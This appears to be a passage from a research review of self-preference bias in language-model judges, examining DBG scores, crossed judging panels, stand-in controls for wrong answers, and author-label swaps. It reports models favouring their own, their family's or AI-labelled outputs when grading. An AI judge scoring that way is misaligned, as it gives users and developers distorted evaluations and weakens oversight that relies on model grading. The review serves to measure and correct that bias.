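The first argument depends on what caused the preference on the maths problems. If the judge chose its own wrong solution because it liked the familiar wording, the same thing could easily happen with essays, and the effect could be larger there because no plain error would count against the familiar text. But the judge may have still believed its wrong answer, which is how Mahbub and Feng explain the preference that remained after paraphrasing. That would be a failure of knowledge, which may have no equivalent on questions of taste. The harmful propensity doesn't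 distinguish the two causes, so a figure such as 86% can't be used to estimate how often a model would wrongly prefer its own essay.

The legitimate ratio is no easier to transfer. On MATH500 it was high because the strong judges solved many more problems than most of their rivals. People disagree about whether a model has a similar advantage in writing cover letters, so assuming that most of its preference for its own letters is earned would beg the question.

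Some evidence also suggests that self-preference depends on the task, even when correctness can be checked. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were less willing to accept a program-verified correction to their own draft than a model that hadn't written it. The models showed little or no self-preference. If the causes lay entirely in the model, switching from choosing between answers to accepting a correction should have made little difference. The contrast is only suggestive, because revising a draft is a different task from judging and the two experiments used different material. But it makes a direct test on essays or applications more important, using some other quality standard in place of an answer key.

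## Other models' scores as the measure of quality

Open-ended tasks such as writing essays and cover letters have no answer key, so researchers who study self-preference on them often use other models' scores as the measure of quality. If a judge scores its own essay higher than the other models do, the difference may be self-preference. This method costs far less than hiring people, but it depends on how well the other models judge.

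### The DBG score

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues (not the group behind the answer-key experiments) call their version of this measure the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judgment. A judge compares its own answers with another model's on 500 prompts. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 compare the same answers, and their combined votes pick a reference winner for each prompt. Then

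DBG = share of prompts where the judge picks its own answer − share where the reference models pick it.

In the logistic model of choice, this is the average of logistic(Q + bias) − logistic(Q), where Q is the quality gap in favour of the judge's answer. If the reference models measure Q correctly, an unbiased judge scores zero however good its answers are.

Subtracting the reference models' preference rate can change which judge appears to favor its own answers. On a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, but the reference models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points. Llama preferred its own answers half the time, but the reference models preferred them only 45.5% of the time, so its score is +4.5 points.

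| Judge | Writer of the other answers | DBG score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | Llama 3.1 8B, assistant version | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant version | Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models show less self-preference, but a small model can get a high DBG score just by judging badly. The published figures imply that the reference models preferred the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in about 18% of its comparisons with the assistant version, while the base version preferred itself in about 44%. If it had chosen at random, it would have picked itself 50% of the time and scored 32. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, random choices would produce the observed score of 41.7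 if the reference models preferred its answers in 8% of comparisons, which is plausible against a model 140 times its size. Using larger judges is still good advice, but the reason may be that they're better at telling answers apart.

The larger models' scores are small enough to be noise. If a judge and the reference models disagree on a quarter of 500 prompts, the 95% margin on the DBG score is about four points. The reference models also make errors. When people compared 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, they preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, and the reference models preferred it 66% of the time. These totals are close, but people and the reference models agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs.

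Chen and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style, and left it out of the reference panel for this test. With an "attractive" style, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 when its opponent was the 70B version. This could mean that the judge had favoured its own style. But rewriting may also have brought the two models' answers closer in quality, which would lower a coin-flipper's score as well. (The next section covers a re-test of the DBG data.)

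### Having every judge score every writer

To tell a careless judge from a partial one, a researcher needs to know how the judge treats text that it didn't write. In a crossed design, every judge scores every writer, and each score then splits into parts:

score = overall average + judge severity + writer quality + remainder.

Judge severity is the difference between the average score a judge gives and the overall average. Writer quality is the difference between the average score a writer receives and the overall average. The remainder is the part of a score that these don't explain. Self-preference makes the remainder positive when a model judges its own writing.

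In this invented example, models A, B and C score their own and each other's essays out of ten. B is a lenient judge and C is a harsh one. A writes the best essays and C writes the worst. Each model adds 1.5 points when it scores its own essay. The remainders are in brackets.

| | Essay by A | Essay by B | Essay by C | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.5 (+1.0) | 5.0 (−0.5) | 4.0 (−0.5) | 5.5 |
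| Judge B | 7.0 (−0.5) | 7.5 (+1.0) | 5.0 (−0.5) | 6.5 |
| Judge C | 5.0 (−0.5) | 4.0 (−0.5) | 4.5 (+1.0) | 4.5 |
| Writer's average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Judge A has average severity, and writer A is one point above average, so we expect A to give its own essay 6.5. It gives 7.5, which leaves a remainder of 1.0. The remainder is smaller than the 1.5-point bonus because the bonus also raises the averages used to calculate the expected score. To recover the full bonus, we subtract a judge's remainder for the other essays from its remainder for its own, which gives 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5.

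Comparing the score each judge gives its own essay with the scores it gives the other two would mismeasure its bias. Judge A scores its own essay 3 points above the average of the others, and judge C scores its own no higher than the others. A would look very biased and C fair, although both add the same bonus to their own essays.

### Family preference in a crossed panel

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error can distort real results. A judge from each of four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw text it had written, so the study measures family preference.

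Awuni and colleagues define support as the share of comparisons in which a judge picks a family's answer. If the verdict flips when the answers are shown in the other order, each answer gets half a win. Their corrected statistic, the lift, compares different judges' support for the same family's answers. A simpler statistic subtracts a judge's average support for the other families from its support for its own. Across the four families, that statistic has a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. The lift doesn't need an adjustment for severity, because a judge that must pick a winner can't be lenient to everyone.

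| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift (points) | Uncorrected statistic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The uncorrected statistic makes Qwen look far more biased than the others and Yi slightly biased against itself. After the correction, all four families favor themselves by 3 to 8 points, with an average of 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

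The correction doesn't fully solve the problem of careless judges. Other judges rated Yi's answers below average, so a Yi judge that chose at random would also have shown a lift, by favoring those answers 50% of the time. The actual Yi judge favored them slightly less often than that, so its lift is weak evidence of family preference. Gemma's lift is stronger evidence because support rose from 45.9% to more than 50%, and random choices would have raised it only to 50%.

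Awuni and colleagues checked whether people's opinions of the answers could explain the family preference. When they added blind human verdicts on 248 pairs to their statistical model, the estimated preference stayed about the same. But the two people who gave the verdicts agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they read, so the check could have missed real differences in quality.

Familiarity is a more promising explanation. Text from a judge's own family was roughly twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for predictability, the estimated family preference fell by 61%. This fits the familiar-wording explanation of the synonym results in the paraphrase experiments. They don't claim that predictability is the cause, since good text might also be more predictable to a judge.

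The position effect makes the size of the preference hard to estimate. Swapping the order of the answers flipped the verdict in 55.4% of cases overall and 78.8% for Gemma. A judge that picks its preferred answer with the same probability p in either order contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%, so Gemma's verdicts must have depended on the order. Flipped verdicts also pull the lift toward zero. The average preference was 21.1 points on the pairs with stable verdicts, but those pairs are not a representative sample of all pairs. All four model families date from 2024, and the section on stated authors covers own-family results for newer models.

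### Judges that respond differently to quality

A regression can allow some judges to respond to quality more strongly than others. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score all the answers on six measures, such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained raters also scored each answer. The regression, leaving out a constant for each measure, is

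judge's score = severity + sensitivity × human score + own-text bonus + same-family bonus.

Every judge has its own severity, sensitivity and own-text bonus. A judge that ignores quality gets a sensitivity near zero, so its scores for its own weak answers no longer look like favouritism.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, around 0.02, when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about that far apart, so a bonus could change which of them ranks higher.

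The human scores may not have captured all of the quality gap. Agreement between the raters averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because most answers got similarly high scores. If GPT-4o's answers were better in ways the raters missed, the regression would count its correct preference for them as self-preference.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues also tested whether model scores could replace human ones. They excluded one family's models from the writers and judges being studied, then used that family's average scores as the measure of quality. The estimates of self-preference for the remaining models were similar to those based on human scores. This supports using outside models to measure self-preference, though human and model raters could also have missed the same differences in quality.

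The regression also assumes that, apart from self-preference, judges and people have the same tastes. A judge that likes long answers more than people do, and also writes long ones, would seem to favour itself. Controlling for length hardly changed the estimates here, but other features of style could have the same effect.

### Pairs that other models rate as equal

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that other models rated as equally good, instead of adjusting for quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 questions. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores out of ten were within 0.25 points of each other. The 20 models then judged these pairs in both orders, and an answer won only if the judge picked it both times.

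Their measure of self-preference is

how often the judge's own answer wins − how often another model's answer wins when neither is the judge's.

| Judge | Own answer wins | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

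Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Yang and colleagues found no clear link between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference.

The baseline can't completely remove the effect of general tastes in style and length, although they say it does. Either answer in a pair can be the one whose wins count toward the baseline, so on average the baseline is half the judge's consistent verdicts. This accounts for verdicts that flip with the order, but not for a style that many judges like. If LongCat writes in such a style, other judges would also pick its answers over supposedly equal ones, and its 30.7 points would partly reflect a common taste. Claude's negative figure could similarly reflect a style that many judges dislike. Having other judges read the same pairs, as Awuni and colleagues do, would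 test this.

The paired answers may not be equal in quality either. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, more than twice the allowed gap. When three experts sorted answers from deliberately difficult cases into groups of equal quality, they agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the two scoring models.

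### When every judge has the same bias

A crossed panel can detect self-preference because different judges give extra credit to different models' text. If every judge gives extra credit to all AI text, their scores don't differ in this way, so the panel can't detect the bias.

The next example adds a human writer, H, to the three models. All four essays are equally good, and no judge favours its own essay, but every judge adds one point to any AI essay. Judge B is still lenient and judge C is still harsh.

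| | Essay by A | Essay by B | Essay by C | Essay by H | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.75 |
| Judge B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.75 |
| Judge C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| Writer's average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.75 |

The calculation puts the AI writers 0.25 points above average and the human 0.75 below, so it counts the whole one-point bias as a difference in quality, and every remainder is zero. Fair judges reading AI essays that really were one point better would have produced the same table. Adding more models with the same bias would only make the false quality gap look more certain. The method can therefore detect models favouring themselves over each other, but not a preference for AI text that they all share.

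Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that when two hidden factors, quality and something irrelevant, both affect the score of every judge on a panel, no number of scores is enough to identify which factor is quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved a similar result about quality and style.

Models do often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so by the same kind of correction that applied to repeated choices by one research assistant, the panel is worth

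9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent judges. Kohli's items don't test for a preference for AI text, but they show why a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Partial remedies

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates the shared factors behind a panel's scores and normally assumes the strongest one is quality. This is reasonable when judges mostly respond to quality. But if half the texts are human and half are AI, all of them are about equally good, and every judge prefers AI, the strongest shared factor may be AI authorship. The method would then label the bias as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the factor when that assumption is doubtful.

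Shin and Sala instead change the formatting, length or order of a text while trying to preserve what matters, and have the same judges score both versions. They then give less weight to the scoring patterns that shift with these changes. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, this raised the panel's accuracy to 64.6%, compared with 51.7% for a majority vote and 59.6% for the best earlier method. The gain was smaller on most other datasets, and on one the earlier method did better. A researcher could apply the same idea to AI-typical wording, but would again have to show that the rewriting left quality unchanged.

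The most direct remedy is to have people rate a sample of the texts and use their ratings to correct the panel's scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend correcting separately for text from the judge's own model family and for other text. In a test for a preference for AI text, the important split is between AI and human writers, as another invented example shows.

| | AI texts | Human texts | Gap |
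|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's average for all texts | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Panel's average for the sample | 6.2 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| People's average for the sample | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Correction (people − panel) | −0.8 | +0.1 | |
| Corrected average for all texts | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 |

Separate corrections shrink the gap from 1.0 to 0.1. A single correction of −0.35 for every text would lower the averages to 5.65 and 4.65 and leave the gap at 1.0. The sample needs enough raters as well as enough texts, for the same reason that six research assistants made a weak baseline.

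As with the research assistants, human ratings reflect the raters' own tastes. If models add m points to AI text regardless of quality and people add h, subtracting the human gap from the panel's gap gives m − h, and collecting more ratings won't isolate m. Anchoring the panel to people therefore measures how much more models prefer AI text than people do, which is how Kulveit and colleagues define AI–AI bias.

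## Does a judge favour its own errors more than other models' errors?

A judge that got a maths problem wrong may also be unable to grade it, so if it picks its own wrong solution over a correct one, it may be confused rather than biased towards itself. The harmful propensity doesn't show which explanation is right, because it covers only questions that the judge got wrong. A judge that guessed on all of those questions would pick the wrong answer half the time, whether it or another model had written that answer.

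Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who can't solve an exam question and, when given the same question as multiple choice, may guess or rely on superficial clues. To find out how much of a judge's apparent self-preference comes from this kind of guessing, they measured how often it also chooses wrong answers that it didn't write.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

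Their control replaces the judge's inferior answer with a stand-in, an answer from another model that also lost to the same opponent on the same question. The question, the judge and the opponent's answer stay the same. The judge's excess preference for itself is then

excess = P(picks own inferior answer over the opponent's) − P(picks the stand-in over the opponent's).

For example, Qwen2.5 72B failed some MATH500 problems that GPT-4o solved. When Qwen compared its own wrong solutions with GPT-4o's correct ones, it gave its own an average vote probability of 40.6%. When other models' wrong solutions to the same problems replaced Qwen's, the average was 17.6%, or 23.0 percentage points lower. Without this control, the whole 40.6% would count as harmful self-preference.

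Roytburg and colleagues average each vote probability over both orders of the two answers. If a question has several stand-ins, they average over those too. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

### Four earlier experiments, re-tested

They applied the control to 37,448 pairs from four earlier studies: the answer-key experiments of Chen, Wei and colleagues; the DBG experiments of Chen, Wang and colleagues; Panickssery's news summaries; and Mahbub and Feng's reading questions. The table shows eight of the results. The stand-in column is the first figure minus the excess.

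| Judge | Task | Picks own inferior answer | Picks stand-in | Excess (points) | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Truthful answers | 28.9% | 16.6% | 12.3 | 283 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | 42.4% | 39.3% | 3.1 | 690 |
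| Qwen2.5 7B | Reading questions | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 | 2,259 |
| GPT-4 | CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong maths solutions about a third of the time, but it picked other models' wrong solutions slightly more often, so its rate does not show self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B picked its own wrong solutions much more often than other models'. Its figure of 54.1% is well below the 86% that Chen, Wei and colleagues reported, probably because their average gave weak and strong opponents equal weight.

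According to the full paper's main text, the control accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, leaving 10.4%. The abstract describes a confound that "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%", which might wrongly suggest that the control makes judges' verdicts more accurate. The published results support the main text's meaning. They list the percentage by which the control shrinks each judge's figure on each task, and the 50 percentages outside news summarisation average 89.6%. Including the four for news summaries would raise the average to about 93%.

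The size of the fall varied widely around this average. Qwen2.5 72B's figure on MATH500 fell by less than two thirds, while Llama 3.2 3B's figure on MMLU fell by 167%, to below zero. Counting every fall of more than 100% as exactly 100% would lower the average from 89.6% to about 85%. About half of the results remained statistically significant.

The control also doesn't make the wrong verdicts harmless. When asked to check its own maths, Qwen2.5 72B still gives about half of its vote to its own wrong solutions. But if confusion is the main cause, hiding the author's identity will do little, and using a judge that is better at maths will help more.

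### Where self-preference survives

The excess is clearest among the larger Qwen models. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Qwen2.5 judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −1.5 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| 7B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| 14B | −2.8 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| 32B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 0.5 |
| 72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 |

On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still showed a statistically significant excess preference for their own errors, compared with two on MATH500. Roytburg and colleagues found this surprising for a multiple-choice test with an answer key, and suggest that training may have led the models to prefer certain ways of arguing. The excess also remained on open-ended instructions, where Qwen2.5 32B favoured its own inferior answers by 11.9 points against Llama 3.1 70B. The three smallest Qwen judges showed no excess on these instructions.

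Controlling for how often a judge picks other models' errors can change which judges look most biased. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5 72B was good at spotting bad code and picked its own faulty programs only 25.8% of the time, one of the lowest rates. But it picked other models' faulty programs just 15.5% of the time, so its excess was the highest of the eleven judges.

### Are two wrong answers equally wrong?

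The control works only if the stand-in is about as bad as the judge's own answer. Roytburg and colleagues require only that both lost to the same opponent, so a solution with one misplaced minus sign and a solution that makes no sense would both qualify. If the judge's own errors are usually subtler than the stand-ins', it will choose them more often even if it doesn't favour itself.

This could produce the pattern among the Qwen models, because most other models are weaker than a 72-billion-parameter judge and probably make cruder mistakes. But for the news summaries, GPT-4's stand-ins came from the newer models Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when both were worse than the opponent's, so the excess of −17.8 doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

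Roytburg and colleagues checked this in several ways. Judges that won more often against an opponent had stand-ins from models that also won more often, with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that these models were broadly similar in ability to the judges, but it is only weak evidence about any particular pair of wrong answers. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family, or using questions with more stand-ins, made little difference.

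Two other checks narrowed the set of stand-ins, one to those with the same wrong final answer as the judge and the other to those from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table shows the average excess across MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+ for four judges, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
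| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
| Gemma 2 27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | 3.2 (3.8) |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that their results hold whichever stand-ins they use. But for the three judges with a positive excess, using only the closest models cut that excess by between a third and two-thirds, and only Qwen2.5 72B's is still about two standard errors above zero. This drop would be expected if part of the excess came from comparing strong models' subtle errors with weaker models' obvious ones. These averages also don't match the main results, where Gemma 2 27B had a positive excess on all three tests, so they were apparently calculated differently.

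### Agreement without loyalty

The stand-ins with the same wrong answer help with another problem, which is that a judge may pick its own answer because it still believes it. Suppose a judge gives a 70% vote to any wrong answer it agrees with and 40% to any other wrong answer, whoever wrote them. If 60% of the stand-ins share its error, they receive an average of

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%,

and the judge shows an excess of 12 points with no preference for its own writing. If every stand-in shared its error, the excess would be zero.

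Models often share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a multiple-choice legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong. On a multiple-choice test like MMLU, many stand-ins may therefore already share the judge's error, and the control would remove much of the effect of agreement. Wrong answers to maths problems can vary more, so agreement could contribute more to the excess there.

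Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B still favoured their own versions by 8 to 13 points when every stand-in had the same wrong answer as the judge. Each gap was at least three standard errors above zero. Agreement with the final answer can't explain this preference. The judges may have recognised their own explanations or found the wording more familiar, but their explanations may also have been more convincing.

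Roytburg and colleagues also found that judges were about as uncertain when voting on their own wrong answers as when voting on stand-ins. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when the vote is split 50–50, and the two entropies had a correlation of 0.85. They take this as further evidence that confusion drives the votes. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge favours. A judge that gave its own wrong answers 70% of the vote and stand-ins 30% would be equally uncertain about both, despite an excess of 40 points.

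### Small samples and model-made labels

The control has the least data on the judges with the largest excesses, because strong models make few errors. Qwen2.5 72B's excess on MATH500 was 20 points, but the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30, so its size is uncertain. The excess also varied with the opponent, from 4.9 points against Mistral 7B to 38.8 against GPT-3.5. Against Mistral 7B, Qwen gave the stand-ins about 95% of its vote, which left almost no room for an excess.

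On instructions, truthfulness and translation, the three DBG reference models decided which answers were inferior. Agreement between pairs of these models ranged from 0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 labelled the news summaries, using a prompt that the researchers had first checked against a small set of human judgments.

Some answers labelled inferior were therefore probably better, and a judge that picked them was right. These labelling errors would largely cancel out if they were equally common for the judge's own answers and the stand-ins. But if the labelling models undervalued Gemma's style, for example, more of Gemma's supposedly inferior answers would actually be better, and Gemma would seem to favour itself when it correctly picked them. Roytburg and colleagues recommend human labels for this reason.

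### Reasoning before the verdict, with the control

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with five judges and measured the excess over stand-ins. The table shows this excess in percentage points, before and after adding reasoning.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
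| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

With reasoning, the excess fell in 11 of 15 comparisons across the three tests, including all five on MMLU. By the study's own measure, then, reasoning helped more often than not, though it made two Qwen judges much worse on maths. Roytburg and colleagues call the results inconsistent and say that self-preference on MMLU generally rose with reasoning, but that is true only of the raw rates, which rose for four of the five judges. The comparison is imperfect because the number of cases also changed. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had 58 cases on MMLU without reasoning and 591 with it.

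### Newer judges

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge read one output and decided whether it met a single requirement that a computer could also check, such as passing a particular test of a program. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it passed failed outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

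On coding problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and Qwen3 235B's was 0.8. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few clearly differed from 1.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 may mostly reflect a failure to detect its own errors, rather than a preference for its own work. It was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so it rarely passed other models' bad programs. But its own bad programs contain errors it missed when writing them, and it could easily miss them again when judging. Pombal and colleagues tried to rule this out by grouping outputs according to how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but GPT-5 may still be unable to detect some errors that most judges catch easily. A stricter test compares its verdicts on its own failures with its verdicts on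 another model's failures on the same requirement. When Pombal and colleagues did something like this with medical conversations, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.30 times as often as GPT-oss 120B's and 1.46 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. These ratios still show self-preference, but far less of it. In this test, a majority vote of five models decided what counted as a failure.

They also found that asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason more didn't lower their ratios. The models could still have made fewer mistakes in their own favour. For example, if a judge's rate of wrongly passing its own failures fell from 20% to 6%, and its rate for other models' failures fell from 20% to 4%, the ratio would rise from 1.0 to 1.5.

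Without such a control, current models strongly prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Ansari and colleagues say that differences in quality cancel out because every judge ranked the same text. But this comparison doesn't remove the effect of the judge's own mistaken beliefs. A model that wrongly thinks a drug is safe may recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. A test for this would also need the judge to rank another model's answer that makes the same mistake.

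### A control for human and AI writers

None of these results measures bias against human writers, because every stand-in is AI-written. The news experiment includes human summaries, but only as opponents. A judge that favoured any model's summary over a better human one would treat its own summaries and the stand-ins alike, so its excess would be zero. The studies by Pombal and colleagues and Ansari and colleagues compare models' outputs only with each other.

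An equivalent control for human writers would use a human text as the stand-in:

AI excess = P(picks inferior AI text over the opponent's) − P(picks equally inferior human text over the opponent's).

The AI text should come from a model unrelated to the judge, so that self-preference doesn't affect the result. If a judge picked wrong AI solutions 45% of the time and equally wrong human solutions 30% of the time, it would favour the AI errors by 15 percentage points. The researcher should repeat the test with equally good texts, since a judge might treat AI and human writers differently only when neither has made an obvious error.

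Matching human errors with model errors would be harder than matching errors between models. People skip steps and make slips that models rarely make, and their wrong answers may be shorter. Length alone could greatly affect a judge's scores. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment in which long medical answers scored highly even when paired with unrelated questions. A researcher could have a model rewrite a person's wrong solution at the same length and keep the error, but would have to check that the model hadn't corrected it. For essays, people would have to decide which texts were equally weak.

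It also matters more in comparisons between human and AI writing when a judge can't tell which essay is better. The judge may fall back on length or fluency, and if AI text is usually longer and more fluent, human writers will lose more often. A judge that understood the essays better might treat human writers more fairly, even if its taste in style stayed the same.

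## Changing only the stated author

An experimenter who uses one text and changes only the author's name doesn't have to show that two texts are equally good, or equally bad. In the logistic model of choice, quality and style cancel out:

log odds under one label − log odds under another = a × (difference between the labels).

What remains is the label effect.

The method comes from research on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on CVs and found that employers responded to some names more than others. Huber and colleagues (2022) changed the stated author of an academic paper and found that referees rated it as more novel, relevant and clearly written when the name was a Nobel laureate's.

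### Queneau and GPT-4 under each other's names

Haverals and Martin applied the method to literary style in *The human-authorship halo*, which they first posted in 2025 as *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*. The human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells an incident on a bus in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of the retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same styles. People and models then chose the version that better matched each style.

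The 556 people saw the texts with no authors named, the true authors named or the authors swapped, and 13 models did the same task. In a second study, 14 models each wrote a version in each of the 30 styles and judged all 14 models' versions against Queneau's. The table gives the AI preference rates.

| Choosers | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
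| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's texts | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 14 models, all models' texts | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

The last column counts the label effect twice, because a swap gives the AI text a human label and Queneau's text an AI label. The swap shifted the 13 models' preferences by 1.44 in log odds, so one set of labels shifts them by about 0.72. If two passages were equally good, these models would choose the one with the human label 67% of the time, and people would choose it 57% of the time.

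The original labels named Queneau, but his fame doesn't seem to explain the result. The effect was about as large with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and with labels that credited the AI text to an award-winning AI and the other text simply to a human. The second study also shows that the penalty isn't specific to GPT-4's writing. Its size varied, though. Across the 196 combinations of judge and AI writer, the effect of the swap ranged from 70 points in favour of the human label to 7 points against it.

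### Reasons that follow the label

In the second study, each judge compared the same two passages under true and swapped labels and explained its choice. The choice changed in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. Some of these changes were probably chance, since models don't always give the same answer twice. But the net shift was about 26 points toward the passage labeled as human, so roughly 29 of the 32.5 points were changes toward that label and 3 were changes away from it. If chance produces equal numbers of changes in each direction, it accounts for only about 7 points.

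The models' explanations also changed when the labels were swapped. Wright's Cockney version spells the accent phonetically, whereas GPT-4's uses mostly ordinary spelling with some slang. In the first study, the models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time under true labels and 90% under swapped ones. They praised Wright's spelling as a commitment to the accent when her version was labeled human, but Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled AI.

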